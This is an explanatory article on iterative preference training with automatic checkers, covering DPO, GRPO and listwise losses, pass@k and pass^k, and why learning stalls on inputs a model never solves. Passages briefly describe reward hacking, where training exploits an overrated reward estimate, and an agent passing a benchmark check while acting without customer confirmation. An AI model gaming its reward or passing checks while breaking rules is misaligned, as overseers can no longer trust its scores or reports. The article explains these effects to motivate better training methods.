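# Iterative preference training on checker-scored outputs, and whether it reaches inputs the initial model never solves

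## What is checker-scored preference training, and how is its success measured?

Checker-scored preference training is a method for improving a language model on tasks where a program can distinguish good outputs from bad ones. The model answers the same input several times, and a checker, an automatic procedure outside the model, scores each output. A training step then makes the higher-scored outputs more probable relative to the lower-scored ones, and the updated model produces the outputs for the next cycle. Each cycle is called a round, and the model before the first round is the initial model, which papers often call the base model. Most examples come from mathematics and programming, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with a known one or run the code.

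The model generates its own solutions and the checker only selects among them, so nobody has to show the model how to solve a problem. This makes the method inexpensive, but it also creates the main difficulty, because the checker has nothing to select if the model never produces a correct output.

### One problem through one round

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear version of the loop. The initial model was Llama-2-70B-Chat, an openly released model from Meta, and the training inputs were about 7,500 school word problems from a dataset called GSM8K. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model must find how many she sold altogether, which is 72.

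In the first round, the model writes 30 solutions to this problem, each with its working and a final number. Sampling is partly random, so the solutions differ. Suppose 17 of them halve 48, add the resulting 24 to 48 and get 72. The other 13 are wrong. Some double 48 instead of halving it and get 144, while others stop at May's 24. The checker compares only the final number with the stored answer, giving a 1 to the 17 solutions that match and a 0 to the rest. Pang and colleagues then form ten preference pairs for the problem, each with one passing and one failing solution. Across the whole training set, they get 55,000 to 60,000 pairs a round.

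Training raises the probability of the passing solution in each pair relative to the failing one. The loss is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which measures this gain against a reference model, here a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round. The updated model then answers Natalia's question another 30 times. If training has worked, more than 17 of the new solutions end in 72. Over four rounds, accuracy on GSM8K's separate test problems rose from 55.6% to 81.6%.

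A problem yields pairs only if it has both a winner and a loser. Pang and colleagues drop problems where all 30 solutions pass, since these have no loser. When all 30 fail, they add the dataset's human-written solution as a winner, so their result does not isolate what a model can learn from its own outputs on problems it never solves.

### What a checker certifies

*STAIF* (2026) defines a checker in its simplest form, as a function V(x, y) that returns 0 or 1 for an input x and an output y. The meaning of a 1 depends on the procedure the checker uses.

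An answer matcher checks only whether the final answer agrees with a stored one, not whether the working is correct. The comparison takes some care because the same number can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a dedicated toolkit for it. Before training, they also removed proof problems, which matching cannot easily grade, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly without any useful reasoning.

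A test suite checks code by running the program the model wrote. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Code that passes those tests may still fail on other inputs. Similar checks exist for agents, which are models that act through software tools. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has a model handle customer-service requests, then compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the only state that correct handling could produce. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass and still break a rule, for instance by issuing a return that the customer never confirmed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applies several pass/fail checks to each of 507 business tasks and multiplies the results,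 so a single wrong or unnecessary change to the records fails the whole attempt.

Formal methods certify more. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, turned a language model's driving instructions into a small automaton and used a program called a model checker to verify it against traffic rules written in logic. The verification covers every starting situation in their abstract model of the road, but assumes that each action the automaton takes succeeds. The score is the number of rules satisfied, so one output can score higher than another even when both break some rules. A proof checker such as Lean goes further and verifies every step of a formal proof, though the formal statement may still not express the intended theorem.

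Earlier training scores came from human opinion. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out to simplify a procedure in which people choose the better of two outputs. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that predicts these choices, and train the language model to score highly with it. A reward model can grade a poem or an apology, which no answer matcher can. But its score is an estimate, and training can push the language model towards outputs that the estimate overrates, which researchers call reward hacking.

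*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, gives this as a reason for using fixed rules on mathematics, code and logic. The company kept reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no rule was available. It limited these preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final training stage because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

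A checker applies the same rule to every output and does not need retraining as the model changes. It can still be wrong, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) notes that real verifiers are rarely perfect. People still have to supply the reference answers, tests or specifications, so human work moves from judging outputs to preparing problems. Where nobody can write a checking rule, good scores remain hard to get, as *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) observes.

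### From STaR to GRPO

This iterative training loop was in use before preference losses were added to it. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a six-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on arithmetic and commonsense questions. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer, trained the original model on them with ordinary supervised learning, and used the improved model to produce the next batch. Later papers call this kind of training, which learns only from passing outputs, rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

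Zelikman and colleagues also found that the model eventually stops solving new problems, because the loop gives it no direct training signal from the ones it fails. To fix this, they showed the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it. With that addition, accuracy on sums of up to five digits reached 89.5% after sixteen cycles. The model had started below 1% on two-digit sums.

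In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, a simpler way to learn from human comparisons. They showed that one loss, computed directly on pairs of outputs, could replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning that followed it. The loss doesn't require the comparisons to come from humans, and in the same year Yang and colleagues used their traffic-rule verifier to make them instead. The share of rules that the model's driving instructions satisfied rose from 60% to above 90%. In 2024, Pang and colleagues combined a preference loss, an answer matcher and repeated rounds of training on reasoning problems.

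*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has since become more popular than checker-scored preference training. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each output's score with the average of its group, so it needs no pairs. In that first version, the scores came from a reward model trained on rule-based judgments of correctness. *Tülu 3* (2024), an open training recipe that also used DPO, gave training directly on checker scores its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek then combined GRPO with rule-based scores for correctness and format, and its model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Many groups copied the recipe, and most of the open replications that *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists used GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

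*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes GRPO and a related method, DAPO, as the usual choice in 2026 where outputs are easy to check. Iterated DPO is also still used. *Mining or Synthesis?* analyses it on mathematics with a verifier, and *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance* (2026) uses it to train a model that writes supplementary text for a second model. The second model's success on the task usually determines which text is preferred.

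The choice between the two families may matter less than their different origins suggest. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model that initially scored 47.4% on a mathematics test. DPO on outputs generated once in advance raised its score to 53.7%. GRPO and versions of DPO that regularly drew fresh outputs from the model during training all scored between 57.2% and 58.9%. This is some reason to consider GRPO results when judging preference training, though the evidence comes from one model of eight billion parameters, and training can change more than average accuracy.

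### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

Accuracy on a single attempt hides a difference that matters a great deal for this kind of training. Let p be the pass rate, the probability that one sampled output for a given input passes the checker. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the probability that all k of them pass, which Yao and colleagues introduced as a measure for customer-service agents, is

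pass^k = p^k.

The two are equal at k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, except when p is exactly 0 or 1.

| Pass rate p | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.656 |

Suppose training moves an input from p = 0.3 to p = 0.9. For somebody who can try four times and recognise a correct answer, the chance of success rises modestly, from 0.76 to nearly 1, but for somebody who needs four correct results in a row, it rises from almost zero to about two in three. The model could already solve this input, so training has improved its reliability, or how consistently it succeeds across repeated samples. Coverage is the share of inputs that a model solves at least once within a stated number of samples. It grows when an input leaves the top of the table, and the step from 0.3 to 0.9 barely changes it.

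Nobody observes p directly. The standard procedure, from Chen and colleagues, draws n samples for an input, with n at least as large as k, counts the c that pass, and computes

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no passing output. With ten samples of which two pass, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four contain no success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 0.67. Averaging over inputs then gives the figure for a benchmark.

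Substituting c/n for p in the first formula gives 0.59 for the same data, but Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is biased. It is too low on average because the curve of pass@k against p flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it. For pass^k, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), and substituting c/n for p gives a result that is too high on average. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) nonetheless gives (c/n)^k as its formula.

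Whether a model counts as unable to solve a problem also depends on how many samples it generates. The model that Chen and colleagues tested had a pass rate of 0.005 on one HumanEval problem. At that rate, 100 samples would contain a correct solution about 39% of the time, and 200 samples would contain none more than a third of the time. Across the whole benchmark, the same model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. An unsolved input therefore means one for which the initial model produces no correct output in a stated number of samples.

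Current models still show a wide gap between the two measures. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every business task. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, 51.70% on an average attempt, and only 10.93% on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 solved 66.50% on an average attempt and 47.53% on all 20. If its pass rate had been 66.5% on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% on all 20 attempts, so it must be close to certain on roughly half the tasks and much weaker on the others. The average does not show this spread. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k over a whole benchmark also does not show which tasks became more reliable and which became less so.

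Two questions about checker-scored training follow from these measures. The first is whether the trained model becomes more dependable on inputs that the initial model could sometimes solve, and the second is whether it comes to solve inputs that the initial model never solved in a large, stated number of samples. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that the answers may differ. With one model and one training recipe, GRPO made the most common answer among K samples correct more often but did not improve pass@K. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model, and that it neither predicts nor limits what the model can do after further training.

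## Which ranking objective turns checker scores into updates?

*DeepSeekMath* shows that the common methods for turning checker scores into model updates share one form. For each output, the update includes the change to the model that would make that output more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. A positive coefficient raises the output's probability, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves the output out of the update. The methods differ mainly in how they set these coefficients, especially for failed outputs.

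### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from an objective that developers already used for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fix one input. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training produces output y, π_ref(y) for the same probability under the reference model, and r(y) for the output's score. Training should maximise

(average of r(y)) − β · (average of log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]),

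with both averages taken over outputs that π produces. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the price of leaving the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt. Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

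With a pass/fail checker, the solution multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, which raises a 1% pass rate to 99.6%. The relative probabilities of passing outputs don't change, and an output with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it runs over every possible text. DPO avoids the problem by comparing outputs. Solving for the score gives

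r(y) = β log[π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z,

and the last term is the same for every output to the same input. Rafailov and colleagues then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which a winner y_w beats a loser y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Only the difference between the scores matters, so Z cancels. The last step puts the model in training in the place of π_opt and looks for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. For one pair, the loss is

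L_DPO = −log σ(m), where m = β · ( log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] ).

The margin m measures how far training has raised the winner relative to the loser.

The Bradley–Terry model used in this derivation describes noisy comparisons, such as those people make, so it fits a checker badly. With scores of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the model predicts that the passing output wins only σ(1), or 73%, of its comparisons, but in checker-scored training it wins all of them. DPO on pass/fail pairs therefore doesn't solve the penalised problem for scores of 0 and 1. Its loss keeps falling as the implied gap between the two scores grows, however large the gap becomes.

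### What one update does

A training step moves the model along

β · σ(−m) · (∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)),

where ∇log π(y) is the direction in the model's parameters that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight. It approaches 1 when the model has moved the wrong way on a pair, and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. At m = 2.2, for example, it is about 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

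When a round begins with a fresh copy of the model as the reference, every margin is zero. Each pair then has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, and a weight of one half, however easy or hard the input. At that point, an output's coefficient is proportional to the number of pairs it wins minus the number it loses.

In the clips problem from the previous section, 17 of 30 solutions passed. Pairing every pass with every failure would produce 221 pairs and give each pass a coefficient of +13 and each failure −17, in units of β/2. With only three passes in 30, each pass would get +27 and each failure −3, so each output of the rarer kind gets the larger update. Pang and colleagues formed ten pairs for each problem, so easy and hard problems get the same number of comparisons.

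### Why the winner can become less probable

The loss depends only on the margin, so training can reduce it while both outputs become less probable. If the winner's log-probability falls from −20 to −22 and the loser's from −20 to −30, the winner gains 8 relative to the loser but becomes about seven times less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

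A little algebra shows when it happens. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and take a small step of size s along g_w − g_l. To first order,

- the winner's log-probability changes by s · (|g_w|² − g_w·g_l);
- the loser's changes by s · (g_w·g_l − |g_l|²);
- the difference between them changes by s · |g_w − g_l|², which is never negative.

The step always widens the gap between the winner's and loser's probabilities, but the winner's probability falls if the overlap g_w·g_l exceeds |g_w|². This can happen when the two probabilities depend on the model's parameters in similar ways, because lowering the loser's then lowers the winner's too.

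Razin and colleagues derive a score of the same form from the model's internal representations of the two outputs. In their experiments, it identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement. They also trained models on a single input with one-word answers. When they trained the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. "No" and "Never" have similar representations, so the direction that separates them has little to do with "No" itself, and moving along it can raise the probability of a word with the opposite meaning.

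The consequences depend on where the lost probability goes. In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

Checker-scored pairs look vulnerable to the same effect, because two solutions to an arithmetic problem may share nearly all their working and differ in a single number. Pang and colleagues found that the log-probability of winning solutions fell during ordinary DPO on GSM8K, yet accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.8% in that run. The pass rate is the total probability of all correct solutions, so displacement lowers it only when probability moves to wrong answers rather than to other correct solutions.

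It also complicates the choice of losers. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, suggest that the most useful losers may be wrong answers sampled at low temperature, which keeps the model close to its most probable text. These are the mistakes the model is most likely to make, but they may also resemble the winners most closely.

### Hard labels and the missing limit on the margin

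The derivative of −log σ(m) approaches zero as m grows but never reaches it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one output always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can represent that certainty only with an infinite difference in reward. Substituting this difference into the closed-form solution gives the losing output a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty is, so the penalty no longer keeps the model near its reference.

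With human preferences, this is partly due to a shortage of data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of an output that people would prefer 80% of the time but that wins every comparison in a small sample. More comparisons would correct that estimate, but repeating a comparison with a deterministic checker always gives the same result.

They propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the unbounded reward with the probability of winning, a number between 0 and 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the resulting loss for one pair as

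L_IPO = ( log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2τ) )²,

where τ is the strength of the penalty. This loss has a minimum. At τ = 0.1, training aims to raise the winner-to-loser ratio by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and pulls it back if it goes further.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a fixed target can still leave the loser more probable than the winner. If the reference model makes the loser 1,000 times as probable, a 148-fold improvement leaves it nearly seven times as probable. IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement either. Its loss also depends only on the difference between the two outputs, and Razin and colleagues saw similar drops when they repeated their one-word experiments with IPO.

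*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes another solution, SLiC-HF. Its ranking loss becomes zero once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by a set amount, and a second term directly raises the probability of a good output. Many developers simply stop training early. Pang and colleagues, for instance, chose when to stop by measuring accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems.

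### Pang and colleagues' added likelihood term

Pang and colleagues kept the DPO loss and added a term that raises the winner's probability directly:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y_w) / |y_w|,

where |y_w| is the winner's length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. They used α = 1 and β = 0.1. The added term contains no loser, so nothing in it cancels the push on the winner.

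The likelihood term's relative influence grows during a round. For a winner of 100 tokens, DPO's coefficient starts at β/2 = 0.05, while the likelihood term contributes 0.01. DPO's coefficient falls to about 0.01 when the margin reaches 2.2. Beyond that margin, the likelihood term is larger, so it keeps raising the winner's probability when the contrast with the loser has little effect.

The comparison on GSM8K held the initial model and the data source fixed. After one round, accuracy on the test problems was as follows.

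| Training in the first round | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 55.6% |
| Supervised training on winners, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO alone | 61.8% |
| Supervised training on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| Supervised training on winners | 65.2% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

DPO alone gained 6.2 points and supervised training on the winners alone gained 9.6, but combining them in one loss gained 17.5. Supervised training before DPO didn't help. Pang and colleagues' measurements suggest a reason. Supervised training on the winners also made the losing solutions more probable, almost as probable as the winners, while DPO alone made the winners less probable. Only the combined loss made the winners more probable and the losers less probable.

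This is strong evidence that the term helps on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model, though it may not be the best remedy everywhere. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, removing the most similar pairs worked better than adding a supervised term. Because those experiments concerned refusals rather than correct answers, they don't show which remedy would work better on checker-scored mathematics.

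### Learning without pairs

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the simplest coefficients, 1 for an output that passes the checker and 0 for one that fails. Pang and colleagues' measurements show that training can still change the probabilities of failed outputs.

GRPO uses every output. In a group with scores r_1 to r_G, output i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

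Each token in the output is weighted by this advantage, so training makes outputs that score above the group average more probable and those below it less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion since sampling. A KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, keeps the model close to a reference model. The group average also replaces the second large network that an older method, proximal policy optimization, trains to predict scores.

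GRPO and DPO have different formulas but start with almost the same update. In the clips problem, the average score is 17/30, so before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives each pass an advantage of 13/30 and each failure −17/30. DPO weights passes and failures in the same proportions when every pass is paired with every failure. Dividing by the standard deviation scales all of GRPO's advantages equally, so the proportions stay the same. The updates diverge as training continues because DPO gives less weight to pairs with a large margin, while GRPO keeps each output's advantage fixed and limits its movement by clipping. GRPO also averages over the tokens in each output, so length affects the two updates differently. The similar starting updates may help explain why Lanchantin and colleagues found GRPO so close to the versions of DPO that kept drawing fresh outputs.

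Failed outputs seem to carry useful information. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO outperformed rejection-sampling fine-tuning even when both drew fresh outputs throughout training. That result depends partly on the learned reward model that scored GRPO's outputs, whereas rejection sampling used a simple correctness rule. The GSM8K comparison is cleaner because an answer matcher labelled every output. Supervised training on the preferred outputs alone reached 65.2% accuracy, and adding the rejected outputs raised it to 73.1%.

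### When outputs can be partly right

A test suite can measure how many tests a program passes, not just whether it passes them all. Suppose a model writes four programs, which pass 10, 6, 6 and 0 of 10 tests. A trainer can form preference pairs from them in several ways.

- Pass/fail pairs set the complete program against each of the other three, which makes three pairs.
- A best-versus-worst pair uses only the programs with 10 and 0.
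- All strict pairs include every two programs with different scores. There are five, because only the two programs with 6 are tied.

The trainer could also weight each strict pair by its score gap, so that 10 against 0 counts for more than 10 against 6. In GRPO, scores of 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0 have an average of 0.55, so the advantages before division are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.55. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.357 makes them 1.26, 0.14, 0.14 and −1.54.

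The table compares the coefficients at the first step of a round, when the model still equals the reference. Only the proportions within a row matter. The last two rows belong to objectives that rank the whole group at once.

| Objective | 10 tests | 6 tests | 6 tests | 0 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass/fail pairs | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Best-versus-worst pair | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
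| All strict pairs | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Strict pairs weighted by score gap | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| GRPO advantage before division | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| Full ranking, tie broken arbitrarily | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| Partial ranking, tie left open | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −1.08 |

Pass/fail pairs lower the probability of a program that passes six tests as strongly as one that passes none. Training on all strict pairs treats the middle programs more gently, since each wins one comparison and loses one, but the update at first has the same direction as the one from the single best-versus-worst pair. Weighting each pair by its score gap reproduces GRPO's proportions exactly, because in any group, an output's summed gaps to all members equal the group size times its distance from the average score.

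GRPO's small positive push on the middle programs also depends on the scores of the other programs in the group. If four programs passed 10, 10, 6 and 6 tests, the average score would be 0.8, and a program passing six tests would have an advantage of −0.2.

In *PerPO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared gap-weighted pairs with best-versus-worst pairs. They asked models that read both images and text to give the coordinates of a box around a described object. The score was the overlap between that box and a reference box, which a program can compute. The models produced 20 outputs for each instruction. DPO used the pair with the largest score gap, while PerPO used every pair with unequal scores, weighted by a power of the gap. With the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B, accuracy on one test set rose from 49.3% to 55.1% with DPO and to 59.6% with PerPO. Across three models and eight test sets, PerPO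 beat DPO in 23 of 24 comparisons. But PerPO differed from DPO in both the number of pairs and their weights, so these figures don't show how much the weights contributed.

Zhu and colleagues call the score gap a margin, but their loss uses it as a weight, which changes how strongly each pair affects training. A target margin would instead set the value that m should reach. The DPO derivation gives a natural target, r(y_w) − r(y_l), because m equals that difference at the optimum of the penalised objective. A squared loss like IPO's could use this target in place of a constant. Preference Ranking Optimization, another method in the DPO survey by Liu and colleagues, uses the gap to scale the outputs' log-probabilities inside a ranking loss.

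### Losses on a whole list

A listwise loss treats the group as one ranking. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) connects preference training to learning to rank, an older field that developed such losses for search engines. Each output gets the DPO-style score s_i = β log[π(y_i) / π_ref(y_i)]. The best-known listwise loss, list-MLE, models the ranking as a sequence of picks, first the best output, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each pick, an output's probability of being chosen is exp(s_i) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all outputs j still available. Training maximises the probability of picking the outputs in the correct order.

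List-MLE ignores the size of the gaps between checker scores, so it treats scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. It also needs a complete order, but checkers produce many ties. In the table above, breaking the tie arbitrarily gives two equally good programs coefficients of 0.42 and −0.08.

Liu, Qin and colleagues' preferred loss, LiPO-λ, returns to strict pairs but multiplies each one by

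|G_i − G_j| · |1/D_i − 1/D_j|,

where G_i = 2^(score) − 1 and D_i is the logarithm of one plus the output's current rank under the model in training. Pairs with a large score gap therefore count more, as do pairs in which one output is near the top. With pass/fail scores the first factor is always 1, so only the rank would distinguish the pairs.

The evidence for LiPO-λ comes from summaries and dialogue, where no checker was available. A learned reward model was used both to label eight outputs for each input and to help evaluate the results. In the reward model's evaluation, LiPO-λ's summaries beat the reference summaries 90.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% for DPO on all pairs and 88.3% for list-MLE. Independent human raters also favoured LiPO-λ, choosing its summary as best in 40% of cases, against 19% for DPO and 16% for list-MLE. These results justify testing the loss with checkers,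 but they may not carry over to scores that take only two values.

Jin and colleagues also list a contrastive loss that compares one winner with all the losers together. In the example with four programs, this loss starts with the same proportions as the three pass/fail pairs, then pushes hardest on whichever loser has gained most relative to the reference as training continues. Their experiments also used a reward model.

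### Several checkers and no common scale

Ranking programs by how many tests they pass treats every test as equally important. If one program passes tests 1 and 2 and another passes only test 3, the first ranks higher, though neither passes all the tests the other does. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, handle a similar conflict between qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, using preference ratings rather than checker scores. They average separate rankings with adjustable weights, which a person or procedure still has to choose.

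*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the choice by ranking one output above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more, a relation known as Pareto dominance. All other pairs stay unordered. The paper's method, POLPO, uses the list-MLE model of rankings but maximises the total probability of all complete rankings that agree with the known comparisons.

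Two complete rankings qualify for the programs passing 10, 6, 6 and 0 tests, one for each order of the tied pair, so the tied programs receive equal coefficients. Pareto dominance gives the same five comparisons as strict score differences here, because the program that passes all 10 tests dominates the other three, and each program that passes 6 dominates the one that passes none. The two approaches differ when one program passes more tests than another but fails a test that the other passes.

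Yamashita and colleagues use a small controlled task to show how counting passed checks can mislead. A model had to assemble a program that prints one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11, and a combined word for multiples of both. Each of the 60 inputs was a separate check. After 153,600 sampled programs, GRPO with the share of passed checks as its score averaged 98.07%. But its probability of handling 33, the only input that needed the combined word, was 0.03%, compared with 99.28% for POLPO. That check made up only a sixtieth of the GRPO score, even though no program could be correct without passing it. Partial comparisons can also supply a signal when no output is completely correct, which matters for unsolved inputs.

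### Comparisons with automatic checkers

The same work provides the broadest direct comparison of these objectives with automatic checkers. MBPP and APPS are sets of programming problems with tests, while IFM5 and MulDimIF are sets of requests whose outputs must meet several constraints. On the programming tasks, all methods drew eight fresh outputs per input. The figures are the percentages of inputs whose output passed every check.

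| Method | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | APPS (introductory) | IFM5 | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 57.3 |
| GRPO, complete passes only | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 56.4 | 88.3 |
| GRPO, share of checks passed | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 | 57.1 | 89.1 |
| DPO on all Pareto pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 61.0 | 89.0 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 61.3 | 90.1 |

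Pairwise DPO trails both versions of GRPO on code but leads them by about four points on IFM5. POLPO comes first in every column, though it beats DPO by only 0.3 points on IFM5, and the APPS figures come from a single training run. Giving GRPO graded scores (the share of checks passed) instead of rewarding only complete passes changes its results by a point or less. Yamashita and colleagues describe their DPO baseline as the plain loss on Pareto pairs, so the table does not show how Pang and colleagues' version would have done.

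In one control, they used POLPO's starting coefficients as fixed advantages in GRPO. These are the values POLPO assigns when all outputs have equal scores, as in the last row of the earlier table. On MBPP, the smaller model reached 40.5%, below both ordinary versions of GRPO and well below POLPO's 44.7%. The ranking information helped only with a loss that adjusts the coefficients as the model moves away from its reference.

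The best objective can also depend on how success is measured. On MathIF, where an output must solve a mathematics problem and follow formatting or content instructions, Yamashita and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to answer without extended reasoning. GRPO with complete passes gave the highest mathematical accuracy, 31.4% against POLPO's 26.9%. POLPO followed the instructions far more often, and its outputs met both requirements slightly more often, 21.4% against 20.2%.

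## Why does learning depend on inputs where the scores differ?

A pass/fail checker yields no preference pairs for an input whose outputs all pass or all fail, and GRPO has the same limitation. When all the scores in a group are equal, each one equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is zero in this case, and developers add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

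A group whose outputs all get the same score is called uniform, or zero-variance. Its scores contribute nothing to the update, though a KL penalty, if the objective includes one, still pulls the model towards the reference. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also gets no training signal from an input when every output fails, but it still trains on inputs that the model always solves.

### The chance of a mixed group

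Suppose each of N outputs passes independently with probability p. All of them pass with probability p^N and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. These outcomes exclude each other, so the remaining probability belongs to mixed groups:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N.

| Pass rate p | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
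| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so an input the model solves 99% of the time produces mixed groups as rarely as one it solves 1% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the formula to decide where to apply GRPO at full strength. With eight outputs, at least 83.2% of groups are mixed for any pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8.

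For very hard inputs, the probability of a mixed group is close to N · p, so doubling the number of outputs nearly doubles it. At p = 0.01, it takes 69 outputs to make a mixed group more likely than not, and at p = 0, no number of outputs can produce one.

### Why the signal peaks at one half

The variance of the score shows how much there is to compare. A pass/fail score is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p and its variance is

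p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)².

The variance p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where a single output's score is hardest to predict, and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. It also determines how many preference pairs are available. Two independent outputs get different scores with probability 2p(1 − p), so a group of N outputs contains N(N − 1)p(1 − p) passing–failing pairs on average. With 30 outputs, that is about 218 pairs at p = 0.5 and fewer than nine at p = 0.01.

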